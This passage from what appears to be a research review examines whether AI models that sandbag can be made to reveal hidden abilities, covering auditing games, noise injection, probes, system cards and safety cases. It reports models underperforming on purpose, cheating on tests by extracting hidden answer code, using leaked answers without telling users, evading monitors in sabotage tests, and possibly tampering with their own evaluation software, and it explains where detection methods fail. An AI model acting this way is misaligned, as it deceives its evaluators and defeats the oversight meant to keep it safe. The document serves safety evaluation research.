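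A tester who asks a model to elicit itself will also have a record of what the model wrote. This evidence suggests that the tester would have weak grounds for concluding that the model tried its best because the record contains nothing suspicious, or that it held back because it made strange mistakes.

### Prompts

In their mathematics task, Greenblatt and colleagues put up to ten solved problems in the prompt, but the locked model did no better. Two well-known jailbreaks also failed, and only close copies of the password helped. The researchers treat these results as a check that the lock was not too weak, and do not claim that their models would resist every prompt.

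*The Elicitation Game* found that prompting could recover hidden ability on multiple-choice questions, even from the more resistant model organism. When that organism had to write code, only fine-tuning worked.

The blue team in the auditing game tried solved examples and sixteen other prompts, including Bible verses and instructions to do badly. The team expected the sandbaggers to improve much more than the honest models. Oak improved the most, and the team correctly suspected it after it gained 8 points on the hacking tasks. But Cedar gained less than Yew and the trusted reference model. Honest models sometimes improved with prompts that had nothing to do with the task. Different prompts helped different models, so the team could not use the reference model to judge how large a gain was normal.

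After the trial game, Taylor and colleagues discovered a prompt that the blue team had missed in its 40 person-hours. Telling one sandbagger that it was "a helpful, harmless and honest language model" reliably restored its programming ability. The same sentence made no difference to the original model, so finding it would have given the team good evidence of sandbagging.

Prompts are the easiest thing for a model to write for itself, so these results are discouraging for the simplest form of self-elicitation.

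### Rewards for the model's own attempts

Greenblatt and colleagues also tried to unlock their models without giving them correct answers to copy. In one method, the locked model attempted 640 problems, software marked the attempts, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on the best 64. They repeated this 50 times, for a total of 32,000 attempts.

This training recovered most of the hidden ability in writing and criticizing programs if the locked model was already reasonably good. If it was very bad, learning was slow or never started. On the mathematics problems, for example, the weaker locked models found too few correct solutions for training to reinforce, and a locked model that produced only random text had almost no successes at all. Fine-tuning first on demonstrations of middling quality often helped, because the model then had more successes to learn from.

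These locked models were bad at the tasks, but they were not avoiding success during training. Jang and colleagues trained models to underperform deliberately and found that they could resist reinforcement learning on biosecurity and AI research tasks while still doing well on related tasks. However, fine-tuning on examples of honest work quickly restored the abilities the models had suppressed.

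### Demonstrations

When Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned locked models on correct answers, the models quickly recovered most of their hidden ability. For tasks with long answers, a single demonstration was often enough, and 512 demonstrations were not much better than four. The exam questions needed a few hundred, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains little information and is easy to memorize.

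Good demonstrations did not always fully restore the model's performance. When the task was to explain what was wrong with a program, fine-tuning on reference explanations never raised the model to the score it got with the password, but fine-tuning on explanations from the strong version of the same model did. The reference explanations were correct, but the locked model probably had trouble imitating them, much as Qwen had trouble imitating Claude Opus's software repairs.

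Poor demonstrations helped less. After fine-tuning on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models did better than Llama 7B but often scored far lower than they did with the password. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens an evaluation of Claude 3 in which Anthropic used demonstrations from an earlier Claude to look for dangerous abilities.

In the second phase of the auditing game, the blue team used one demonstration at a time. For each model and test, it chose a problem the model did poorly on and fine-tuned the model repeatedly on a record of Claude Opus solving it, then kept the version that improved most. Cedar always ended up above its password score, and it gained the most on the tests where it had been underperforming the most.

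The blue team ran out of time before it could do this for the hacking tasks. After the game, Taylor and colleagues found that one hacking demonstration would have raised Oak's score by about 35 points, probably enough to expose it as a sandbagger. One correct demonstration of the right task therefore fully restored the performance of both sandbaggers.

"Fully" means that the models at least matched their password scores, but Oak far exceeded its own. The password raised Oak's hacking score by only 13 points, from 28% to 41%. Oak gained 35 points, a recovery of about 270%, and reached about 63%, which is also above the 56% scored by the Llama model from which the red team made it. The demonstration may have repaired damage from the red team's training or taught Oak something about the task. For a safety test, overshooting is better than missing a hidden ability, but the size of the gain is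 then a poor measure of how much the model was hiding.

In tic-tac-toe, one demonstration brought most models close to 100%, because the opponent always played the same way and a model could win every game by repeating the moves it had seen. A gain on a held-out task might therefore mean only that the model had memorized the answer.

### From one task to another

Testers who have no demonstrations of a dangerous task need training on other tasks to carry over to it. Greenblatt and colleagues found some evidence that it can. When they trained a locked model on only one area of mathematics, such as algebra, its performance recovered fully in the other areas. Training on programming alone or mathematics alone helped with both. Training on one area sometimes helped with others even when each area had its own password. But training on an area in which the model had never hidden anything was not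 very effective, and testers would have only that kind of training available if a model sandbagged only on tasks nobody could demonstrate.

In the auditing game, a demonstration of one task did not always reveal sandbagging on another, and this misled the blue team. Cedar sandbagged widely, and a demonstration of one science question raised its hacking score by 17 points and its tic-tac-toe score by 41. Oak sandbagged only on hacking, and a demonstration of a reasoning puzzle raised its reasoning score by 7 points but did not improve its hacking. When the blue team saw that training on reasoning and programming did not improve Oak's hacking either, it concluded that Oak was honest. The team had correctly judged Oak to be sandbagging in the first phase, and changed its answer because of the training results.

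Training a model to stop refusing harmful requests is another way to elicit its capabilities without writing demonstrations of the test itself. It unlocked some models in earlier studies, including *The Elicitation Game*, but in the auditing game it never helped, and it made the models worse at most tests.

Given these results, the plan of training a model on demonstrations and then asking it to elicit itself might work for a model like Cedar. With a model like Oak, the training would not change its performance on the one task where it was holding back, and its self-elicited score on that task would still be low.

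### Honest models improve too

Training on one demonstration could also improve an honest model. Baobab gained 10 points on the science questions after this training, so the blue team continued to believe that it was sandbagging. The trusted reference model gained 10 points on some of the reasoning puzzles. It gained as much after training on a programming example, so improvement after training on an unrelated task did not prove sandbagging either.

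The blue team became less suspicious of Maple after using the method on it, because Maple improved little. Later analysis suggested that the team could also have cleared Yew, except on tic-tac-toe, if it had found time to train that model. Even so, some false alarms would have been hard to avoid.

Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it. Evaluators who only want a reliable score can accept a gain from any model without knowing the reason for it, but they would need to know the reason to accuse a model of sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues recommend that, for now, developers train models on demonstrations of the test tasks, whether or not they suspect sandbagging.

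The false alarms also make it harder to check a self-elicited score against the score of a copy fine-tuned on demonstrations. Since honest models could gain 10 points, a difference of that size would be poor evidence that the model had held back, though it would still be a good reason to use the higher score.

### Looking inside the model

Some methods examine or alter the network itself instead of relying on what the model writes. One is noise injection, which adds random numbers to the weights. This usually makes an honest model perform worse. But if a model is sandbagging, its score may rise, because the noise may disrupt whatever is holding it back before doing much harm to the underlying ability.

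*Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) reports that this rise in performance after adding noise consistently distinguished sandbagging models from ordinary ones on multiple-choice tests. The sandbaggers included models instructed to underperform and models trained to do so. According to a later version of the paper, noise also recovered the full performance of Mistral Large, a model with about 120 billion weights, in a setting where it underperformed without being told to.

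Taylor and colleagues had less success with a version of this after the auditing game. They divided each model's best score at any noise level by its score without noise. The ratio averaged 1.09 on tasks where the models were sandbagging and 1.04 on tasks where they performed well, so a score of 40% would rise to about 44% with sandbagging and 42% without. The ratios varied so much between tasks that this difference was of little practical use. Picking the best of several noisy runs also tends to produce some gain by luck.

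In models that had only been told to sandbag, the same researchers had found that noise roughly doubled the score. Noise may therefore disrupt obedience to an instruction more effectively than it disrupts a trained habit. This can't be the whole explanation, because Jang and colleagues used noise to detect their trained models. The method also requires many runs of each test, which takes a lot of computing time when a single task lasts hours.

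The blue team had better evidence from probes, simple classifiers that it had trained to distinguish honest from dishonest statements by reading a model's internal activity. The probes gave high readings for Cedar on many tests, more consistently than for any other model. But they also reacted to the harmless quirks that the red team had given some models, and they were useless on Oak. The team could not be sure what the probes were measuring, so it largely ignored them and trusted Cedar.

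After the game, the researchers tried sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that people can label. Some features in Cedar and Oak looked suspicious, with labels about errors and hedging. But so did one in the original Llama model, which nobody had trained to sandbag. That feature, the model's strongest during the tests, had a label about refusing unethical requests, although the model had not refused anything. An auditor could easily have mistaken this for sandbagging.

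Attempts to change a model's behaviour by altering its internals have also had mixed results. In *The Elicitation Game*, steering failed to recover hidden ability on the multiple-choice questions, where prompting worked. Newer research tries to choose more carefully where to intervene. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports that sandbagging weakens the connections within groups of attention heads, the parts of a network that move information between words, and uses this pattern to guide its changes to the model. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) warns that a bad actor could use the same knowledge to train sandbagging that resists such changes.

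These methods need the least cooperation, but they were less reliable than a single demonstration, probably because a demonstration also shows what good performance looks like. Noise doesn't provide that information, so testers have to rely on it happening to disrupt whatever makes the model underperform.

### When the suspect model writes its own reasoning

So far, people can mostly read and imitate the reasoning that models write before they answer. If future models reason in a way that nobody else can imitate, testers will be able to write the answer but not the reasoning that should come before it.

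*An Empirical Study of Methods for SFTing Opaque Reasoning Models* (2026) tests ways around this problem. The researchers instructed OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b to fail mathematics olympiad problems and to do everything else properly. GPT-4.1-nano, a weaker model that they trusted, wrote the training answers.

In an easier version of the experiment, the instruction to sandbag was present during both training and testing. In a harder version, it was present only during testing, so the model behaved well throughout training. The table shows each method's results.

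| Training method | Who wrote the reasoning | Result on olympiad problems |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune on the trusted model's answers, with the reasoning left blank | Nobody | Recovered a substantial part of the hidden ability, but which training tasks worked depended on the version |
| Fine-tune on the trusted model's answers, placed after the suspect's own reasoning | The suspect | Made the model worse at the problems, even without an instruction to sandbag |
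| Reward reasoning that makes a given answer more likely | The suspect | Recovered nearly everything with olympiad answers from an honest copy of the suspect, but failed with the trusted model's answers |

Leaving the reasoning blank worked best. In the easier version, it was enough to train the model on ordinary programming solutions, or on chat in which the trusted model talked like a pirate. Neither helped in the harder version, where the researchers succeeded by asking for bad programs and training the model to write good ones. This seemed to teach the model not to sandbag, so as a comparison they asked for programs with pirate-style comments and trained the model to leave the comments out, which also worked.

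The model's performance recovered because it had become worse at following instructions of all kinds, including the instruction to sandbag and requests such as saying the word "cat" three times. It had not learned to avoid sandbagging specifically. A model that underperforms for its own reasons isn't following an instruction to sandbag, so the recovery shows little about the kind of sandbagging that evaluators fear most.

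Training with blank reasoning could also fail if the model learns to perform well when its reasoning is blank but keeps sandbagging whenever it is allowed to reason. The researchers tried to build a model that did this, and training with blank reasoning still brought out its capabilities, but they don't regard that as proof that the method is safe.

The other two methods come closest to self-elicitation, because the suspect model wrote part of its own training material. When the researchers placed the suspect's reasoning before the trusted model's answer, the two often disagreed. In one programming problem, the suspect planned to build a table of prime factors, but the trusted model's answer did something quite different. Training on such pairs seems to have taught the suspect to ignore its own plans. The suspect's performance fell further when it reasoned in more detail, and hardly fell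 when the researchers kept only pairs that agreed. Selecting those pairs requires being able to read the reasoning.

Sandbagging did not cause this failure, because the suspect wrote its reasoning for tasks it had not been told to fail. The experiment instead shows what happens when the reasoning and the answer in an example come from different sources. A model that wrote both would avoid the disagreement between them, but testers would then have to rely on its honesty for the whole example.

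The third method rewarded the suspect model for reasoning that made a supplied answer seem likely. It was unreliable, and performance sometimes rose and then suddenly dropped to zero. It worked best when the supplied answers came from an honest copy of the same model solving olympiad problems, but testers who had such a copy could give it the test directly.

### What these experiments leave out

Researchers trained or instructed nearly all of these models to underperform. A password-locked model may have little more than a reflex, with no goal and no understanding that it is hiding anything. Taylor and colleagues suggest that such models may be easier to elicit than ones that sandbag for their own reasons, because a model with a reason might adapt to what the testers try. It might also perform well when it recognizes that it is being trained, keep its motives, and continue sandbagging elsewhere.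 However, a model that had to work out when and how to sandbag might leave traces in its written reasoning, which a trained reflex does not do.

The hidden abilities may also have been unusually easy to reach, because Greenblatt and colleagues had often trained their models specially in the skill they then locked. On two of the four tasks, fine-tuning on a few *bad* answers slightly improved the scores, which suggests that the locks were somewhat fragile. The researchers also trained some tiny models with the lock from the start, and these needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock, though the total was still small.

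Most of the models were small by current standards. Greenblatt and colleagues used models with about 7 billion weights, the gpt-oss study used one with 20 billion, and both of the red team's sandbaggers in the final game had about 70 billion. One blue team and ten models over two games are too few to calculate how often a method would succeed on models in general. The worked example in the theory section assumed that an outsider with a method that overcomes unwillingness would reveal a dangerous capability 60% of the time. A single demonstration did better than that in the auditing game, but only on two models and with correct demonstrations available.

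The tests also had answers that someone could check. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers work such as security reviews, where a person or a weaker model must judge the result without an answer key. Its model organisms look for security flaws in code and withhold only the hard-to-find ones. An overseer who couldn't find those flaws couldn't demonstrate a correct review and would have no reason to give the model's review a lower score.

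Improving a harness is a form of research. Anthropic's *Automated Researchers Can Subtly Sandbag* (2025) is the closest test of a model that underperforms while doing research for others. Models told to sabotage machine-learning experiments could often do so without a weaker AI monitor noticing, although the researchers thought that people would notice.

None of these researchers asked a sandbagging model to write its own prompts, harness or complete training examples and then measured how much of its hidden ability returned, and no published test of this kind appears to exist. The evidence on self-elicitation comes from cooperative models. In the studies of unwilling models, other people or models controlled the elicitation.

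Researchers could run the missing experiment with existing tools. They could let a password-locked model improve its own harness over several rounds, then compare its final score with its score when given the password and its score after one demonstration. An ordinary password-locked model might be a poor subject, because its habit of underperforming affects how it answers certain questions. It might write an excellent harness and then fail to use it. A more worrying model would also weaken the harness. To tell these cases apart, researchers could give the model the password and test it with the finished harness. If it did well, the harness was sound and the model had held back only in its answers. If it did worse than with a harness it had written while unlocked, it had also held back when writing the harness.

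## Evidence from practice: system cards, evaluators' reports and safety cases

Developers already use AI models to help evaluate themselves, although mostly for jobs other than elicitation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes this practice candidly. A system card is a report that a developer publishes with a new model to describe its abilities and risks.

### A model that debugged its own tests

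Under time pressure before the release of Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Anthropic's staff used the model itself, through the company's coding tool Claude Code, to debug the software that ran its evaluations and to analyse the results. Anthropic acknowledges that a misaligned model (one with goals its developers did not intend) could use this access to influence the measurement of its own capabilities. The company also warns that teams in a hurry may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

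Anthropic concluded that the risk was not significant because it believes its current training methods are unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, coherent goals of its own, and because it found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6.

An outside critic objected within days that this reasoning is circular. The search for bad motives is also an evaluation, so a model that had tampered with the software could have hidden evidence of its motives too. The critic also complained that Anthropic offered only a promise to monitor the risk, with no concrete safeguard.

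The rest of the card answers part of this objection. A different model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, searched the records of the dangerous-capability tests for sandbagging, and a researcher checked what it flagged. The UK AI Security Institute also tested Opus 4.6. But Sonnet 4.5 comes from the same company and may share some of Opus 4.6's faults. Another outside tester, Apollo Research, could not get meaningful results because Opus 4.6 was too aware of being tested.

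A better answer would have been to list the changes Opus 4.6 made, have engineers review them without its help, and rerun some tests with code it had not touched. Anthropic's disclosure mentions none of these steps.

When a model elicits its own capabilities, people can keep the final test out of its reach. But a model that debugs the testing software may be able to change the grader or the stored results, even if it never writes a prompt. Held-out tasks give little protection if the model has edited the program that grades them.

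Debugging and elicitation overlap when a fault in the software holds the model back. Most of GPT-5.6 Sol's gain in Xu's experiment came from preventing crashes and timeouts, which an engineer could reasonably call debugging. But Anthropic did not ask Opus 4.6 to find its own best performance, so the episode is no evidence of how well it would have done at that task.

### Who does the eliciting now

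The table compares Anthropic's evaluation of Opus 4.6 with two later ones. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covered Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards.

| | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and harnesses | Staff revised the prompts for a sabotage test, using cues from published research | METR used its own harness and had a guide to setting up OpenAI's | An automated search wrote prompts for two sabotage tests |
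| Special versions of the model | Several with safety training removed | A "railfree" version | An earlier version with safety training removed |
| Search for sandbagging | A model graded 1,000 records, and staff compared scores over the course of training | METR had access to the raw reasoning but focused on capabilities | A model graded 800 records |

The automated search comes closest to self-elicitation. Anthropic used it for SHADE-Arena, which gives a model a long, ordinary task and a harmful side task. The model has to complete both without being detected by a second model that monitors it. The search looked for prompts that made the first model as stealthy as possible. Anthropic then tried every prompt, including the standard one, on every model in the comparison and reported each model's best result. It did the same for LinuxArena, a similar test on real Linux machines.

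Anthropic does not name the model that wrote these prompts. If it was Mythos 5.1, this was self-elicitation for that model and outside elicitation for the others. Either way, testing the new prompts on older models was a good idea because it helps separate progress in the models from progress in elicitation. Picking the best of several results tends to overstate each model's ability slightly, but overstating it is safer than understating it.

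With its best prompts, Mythos 5.1 completed the side task undetected in about 25% of attempts when the monitor could not see its reasoning, and in 16–17% when it could. The figures for Opus 4.6 were 46% and 18%, but Anthropic had since switched to a stronger monitor, so comparing the two models would be misleading.

The Opus 4.6 system card shows how much the harness can matter in a safety decision. Anthropic's policy required extra precautions for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Opus 4.6 exceeded most of the thresholds Anthropic had set on short tasks, so the decision depended mainly on staff impressions and a survey of 16 employees. None of the 16 thought the model could fully replace such a researcher, even with the harnesses they expected in the near future, but some thought it would be close with a sufficiently powerful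 harness.

A test of making computer code run faster supports them. Opus 4.6 achieved a 427-fold speedup with an experimental harness, more than twice its result with the standard one. Anthropic associates a 300-fold speedup with about 40 hours of expert work, so testers who had used only the standard harness would have put the model below that threshold. The survey asked people to allow for harnesses that nobody had yet built, but their effect is hard to estimate when a single change can double the result.

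Ordinary benchmarks in the same card show smaller effects. Opus 4.6's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 80.8% to 81.4% when a prompt told it to use its tools heavily and write its own tests first. In Anthropic's testing on work in a computer terminal, OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex scored 57.5% with a general-purpose harness and 64.7% with OpenAI's own. OpenAI was therefore sensible to give METR a guide to its harness, since the guide gave an outside elicitor some of the developer's knowledge.

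People can also recognize that they have elicited a model badly. Anthropic tested whether Opus 4.6 could take harmful actions so rarely that pre-release testing would miss them. It concluded that the model was "clearly under-elicited" and that the results were of doubtful value, but it had no other test of this ability ready. A tester who expected less of the model might have taken the same results as evidence that it lacked the ability.

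### Training that removes refusals

For dangerous-capability tests, Anthropic makes "helpful-only" versions of its models, without the training that teaches them to refuse harmful requests. It evaluated several versions of Opus 4.6 from different stages of training, some helpful-only, and used the highest score from any version in its assessment. Including helpful-only versions protects against concluding that a model doesn't know how to make a weapon because it refuses to answer.

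Helpful-only training is a form of elicitation, but it differs from the training on demonstrations that Taylor and colleagues recommend. Removing refusals never helped in their auditing game. A sandbagging model can give plausible wrong answers without refusing anything, so it could continue to do so after helpful-only training.

This training may also weaken a model. In September, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new chemical or biological weapon, partly because the model had few original ideas and was poor at judging its own technical claims. The people who tried to get help from the model generally used a helpful-only version, and Anthropic notes that some of these faults may be more pronounced in that version. If so, the released model could be somewhat more capable than the one they tested. Anthropic ran its automated tests for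 this threshold on the final version, so the decision did not rest only on results from the helpful-only version.

### Looking for sandbagging

Anthropic used several methods to look for sandbagging in Opus 4.6. Sonnet 4.5 read a random sample of 1,000 records from the dangerous-capability tests and graded each one for refusals, deliberate errors, unhelpfulness and any sign that Opus 4.6 had considered these behaviours. A researcher then reviewed every record with a sandbagging score above zero or a score of at least 3 out of 10 for generally concerning behaviour. Anthropic found no explicit sandbagging.

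A sample of this size is large enough to catch obvious sandbagging. If the model had sandbagged in one of every 200 records, a grader that recognized every case would have a more than 99% chance of finding at least one in the sample. A grader that recognized only a tenth of the cases would miss them all about 61% of the time. If the model's wrong answers look exactly like genuine mistakes, no sample is large enough, because a model that sandbags undetected gets the same score as one that can't do the task and could leave the same record.

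Anthropic also checked whether Opus 4.6 had become worse at anything during training, which might happen if a model learned to sandbag partway through. It compared versions of the model on about 200 tasks and looked for those on which even a fairly poor result from an earlier version beat a fairly good result from a later one. There were eight:

- Two were AI research tests on which every version did well and which were prone to cheating.
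- Three concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and later versions refused to answer. The helpful-only version scored highly.
- One was a hacking test affected by a quirk in how the model behaved with shorter contexts.
- Two more were weapons-related tests on which some later versions did worse without refusing.

Anthropic had no clear explanation for the last two and, after what it calls a cursory investigation, attributed them to harmless variation. That may well be right, since a few drops among 200 tasks are not surprising. But a model that had started to sandbag on weapons questions might produce the same pattern. Fine-tuning an earlier and a later version on the same demonstrations would have been a useful further test.

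This comparison would miss a model that had sandbagged from the start. It could also miss one that became more capable and more deceptive at the same rate, because its scores would stay level.

A third method altered the model's internal activity. Researchers recorded it under pairs of prompts, one suggesting a test and the other real use, and subtracted one recording from the other to find a pattern associated with being tested. They then suppressed that pattern while the model answered questions from a biology benchmark. If the model had been deliberately underperforming when it detected a test, its score should have risen. Anthropic found no evidence of sandbagging with this method, but it calls the work preliminary, and its safety policy does not require this benchmark.

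The company admits that subtle sandbagging could "easily go undetected" if the model never mentioned it, but thinks current models are unlikely to sandbag consistently without sometimes stating their intentions. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that we should rely on models continuing to do so, and expects them to stop just when the danger becomes serious.

Anthropic has some evidence that Opus 4.6's written reasoning is informative. It retrained the base model on 11,000 pieces of mathematical reasoning from an earlier version, and separately on paraphrases of them. If the reasoning had depended on a code hidden in the wording, paraphrasing would probably have removed the code, and the second model should have done worse. The two models scored about the same in a mathematics contest. This suggests that people can understand most of the reasoning that helped the model solve these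 problems, but it does not show that the model would write down a motive for failing other tasks.

Later evidence supports Mowshowitz's doubt. Anthropic examined an early version of Mythos 5.1 with a tool that translates a model's internal activity into ordinary language. In one test, the model supported a distressed user through a conversation simulated to span months. Nobody had mentioned a test, but the tool's output described a model whose answers were being scored. In its visible reasoning, the model considered that the conversation might be artificial only briefly and much later. It behaved well throughout, so this was not sandbagging, and the translations could be wrong. But if a model can suspect a test without writing that down, it might also be able to hide its reason for failing one.

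For Mythos 5.1, a model graded 500 records from tests on known biological weapons and 300 from hacking tests. No record scored above 1 out of 10 for sandbagging. The most unusual record ended in gibberish, which did not look deliberate.

Claude models now do much of this checking. Besides grading records, they investigate the internal activity of other Claude models and review Anthropic's finished assessments. Anthropic tested whether this creates a bias by asking models to grade records of bad behaviour attributed either to Claude or to another company's model. Mythos 5.1 was more lenient towards Claude by 0.1 points out of 10. A bias that small would rarely change a decision, but the test measures only leniency towards misbehaviour that the grader can see, not whether related models overlook the same subtle signs.

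### Underperformance that nobody asked for

Models have sometimes underperformed in real evaluations without being told to. Anthropic observed that the helpful-only versions of Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 occasionally refused or underperformed on a small fraction of biology tasks that were harmful or could be put to harmful use. Anthropic does not think this significantly affected its conclusions.

The most likely explanation is that some of the model's reluctance remained after the removal of its safety training. This would be harm aversion, not sandbagging, but it weakens an inability argument just as much. It is also a reason for caution about the grading of records, which found no sandbagging in the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1. The sample may have contained few of the affected tasks, or the grader may not have counted this behaviour as sandbagging.

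OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex is a more worrying case. According to a second-hand account, it occasionally underperformed on purpose in capability tests such as biology trivia, without being explicitly told to. One suggested explanation is that models have read enough about AI safety testing to behave cautiously when a question looks like a test. Without knowing how often this happened, we can't tell how much it lowered the model's scores. Still, the case rules out the assumption that models underperform on purpose only when researchers train or tell them to.

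If that explanation is right, models that are quicker to suspect a test may be harder to measure. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5.2 and its Fable counterpart said they suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic concedes that this makes the two models' behaviour in real use harder to predict. A request to "find the prompts that make you best at hacking" would be an unusually strong hint of a test.

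### When the score may be too high

A resourceful model can also make a measurement unreliable by cheating to raise its score. METR tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. The model cheated on these software-writing tasks more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness.

METR counts an attempt as cheating when the model exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task as intended. In some tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The table shows how the estimate changes when these attempts are treated differently.

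| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR trusts |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks.

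None of the three treatments is clearly right. Counting cheating as success credits the model with software skills it may not have. Counting it as failure understates the model's ability if it could have solved the task honestly. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. Cheating by extracting hidden code from a test also takes skill, and a safety tester might want to know about that skill even if the test was meant to measure a different one.

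METR did not consider any of the figures robust. It relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published post. METR says that this review did not change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the work as formal oversight.

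This was not a test of self-elicitation, because GPT-5.6 Sol did not write the harness and nobody asked it to find ways to raise its own score. But METR notes that the prompts in a harness and the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. A model that edits its own harness could therefore make cheating more likely by accident, for instance by adding an instruction to look for files that might contain the answer. It could also build an exploit into the harness and use it on every task.

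Models do not reliably report using a shortcut either. Anthropic gave its models programming tasks whose solutions were already in the files, such as in a later version of the same software. Mythos 5.1 used the leaked answer without telling the user 70.1% of the time. A model's own account of how it reached a high self-elicited score is therefore a poor substitute for reading the record of what it did.

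### How safety cases argue that elicitation was good enough

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), Goemans, Buhl and colleagues sketch one that covers the risk of hacking. They identify ways a model could help attackers, choose test tasks to represent those ways, and argue from poor results on the tasks that the model can't cause unacceptable harm.

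*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) discusses scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals. A developer could argue that the model can't scheme, that it can't do serious harm by scheming, or that safeguards would stop it if it tried.

These safety cases rely on fine-tuning, guidelines from outside the company, smooth trends across models, and safety margins to show that the elicitation behind an inability argument was good enough. All four become weaker when the model does the eliciting, though to different degrees.

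Fine-tuning is most reliable if people choose the examples and run the training, because demonstrations worked even on models that had learned to underperform. It loses this advantage if the model writes or selects the examples.

Outside guidelines help prevent carelessness. Testers can check from a log that the model completed each step, such as trying several harnesses or repeating failed attempts, but not whether it chose good harnesses. A model that was deliberately underperforming could follow every instruction and do each step slightly badly.

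A smooth trend is reassuring because a sudden drop in ability would stand out. METR used this argument for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which it judged to be a low-risk improvement in line with the trend. With self-elicitation, however, each new model also elicits its own capabilities, so its score may rise because it is better at the task or better at writing harnesses. Testers can separate the two effects by giving the new harness to older models, as Anthropic did with its prompts for the sabotage tests.

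Comparing a model's scores with the trend in its predecessors' scores doesn't help against a model that knows the trend and aims for the next point on the line. The trend may also change for reasons other than deliberate underperformance. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi's commentary on the Mythos 5.2 system card, quotes Anthropic's finding that its models' general capabilities now fit a steeper line better than the single jump it had previously reported. If the expected rate of progress is uncertain, a model can fall somewhat short of it without looking suspicious.

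A safety margin requires the measured score to fall well below the dangerous level, in case better elicitation would raise it. Testers can use past improvements to estimate how much margin to leave for a lack of skill, though it should be generous, since the experimental harness more than doubled Opus 4.6's result. They have no similar way to estimate the margin needed for unwillingness. If a model holds back completely, no margin is large enough, because it can score zero on a task it can do perfectly.

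Therefore, only fine-tuning on outside examples offers much protection against an unwilling model that elicits itself. The other evidence is still worth collecting, mainly because it helps to show that the model was competent at elicitation.

Balesni and colleagues avoid some of this difficulty in their argument from safeguards by assuming that the model may be trying to cause harm. But testers still need to check whether the safeguards would work, often by instructing the model to attack them. If the model sandbags as an attacker, the safeguards will look better than they are.

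### Arguments that depend less on inability

Anthropic has already moved away from relying only on evidence that a model lacks dangerous capabilities. After finding it hard to show that Claude Opus 4.5 lacked certain research abilities, the company promised to write a sabotage risk report for every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5. It did so partly to keep its compliance from depending on what it calls "difficult and subjective assessments of model capabilities".

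In the resulting report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic still claims that the model is unable to do certain things, such as undermine the company's assessment of the model's motives. But it also devotes a section to whether sandbagging could have distorted the results, which is better than assuming that a low score shows a lack of ability.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) combines more kinds of evidence. In it, Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and argues separately that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely and that safeguards would probably prevent some of the worst outcomes. Anthropic acknowledges as a limitation that the models' covert capabilities may be stronger than it believes. It also treats "diffuse sandbagging", which appears to mean poor work spread across many internal tasks, as a danger that needs its own argument.

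This structure is less sensitive to a single self-elicited score, since one mistaken claim need not invalidate the whole case. It gives less protection if the claims could fail together. A model that can evade a monitor may also be able to hide its motives from its assessors, so underestimating its covert capabilities would weaken more than one part of the argument.

Mythos 5.2, in November 2026, had stronger covert capabilities. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, this weakened several of the claims supporting this argument. Anthropic still concluded that the risk was low because it judged the remaining evidence more than sufficient. Mowshowitz broadly agrees, but he worries that the company could dismiss a series of small changes one at a time until the original argument no longer holds.
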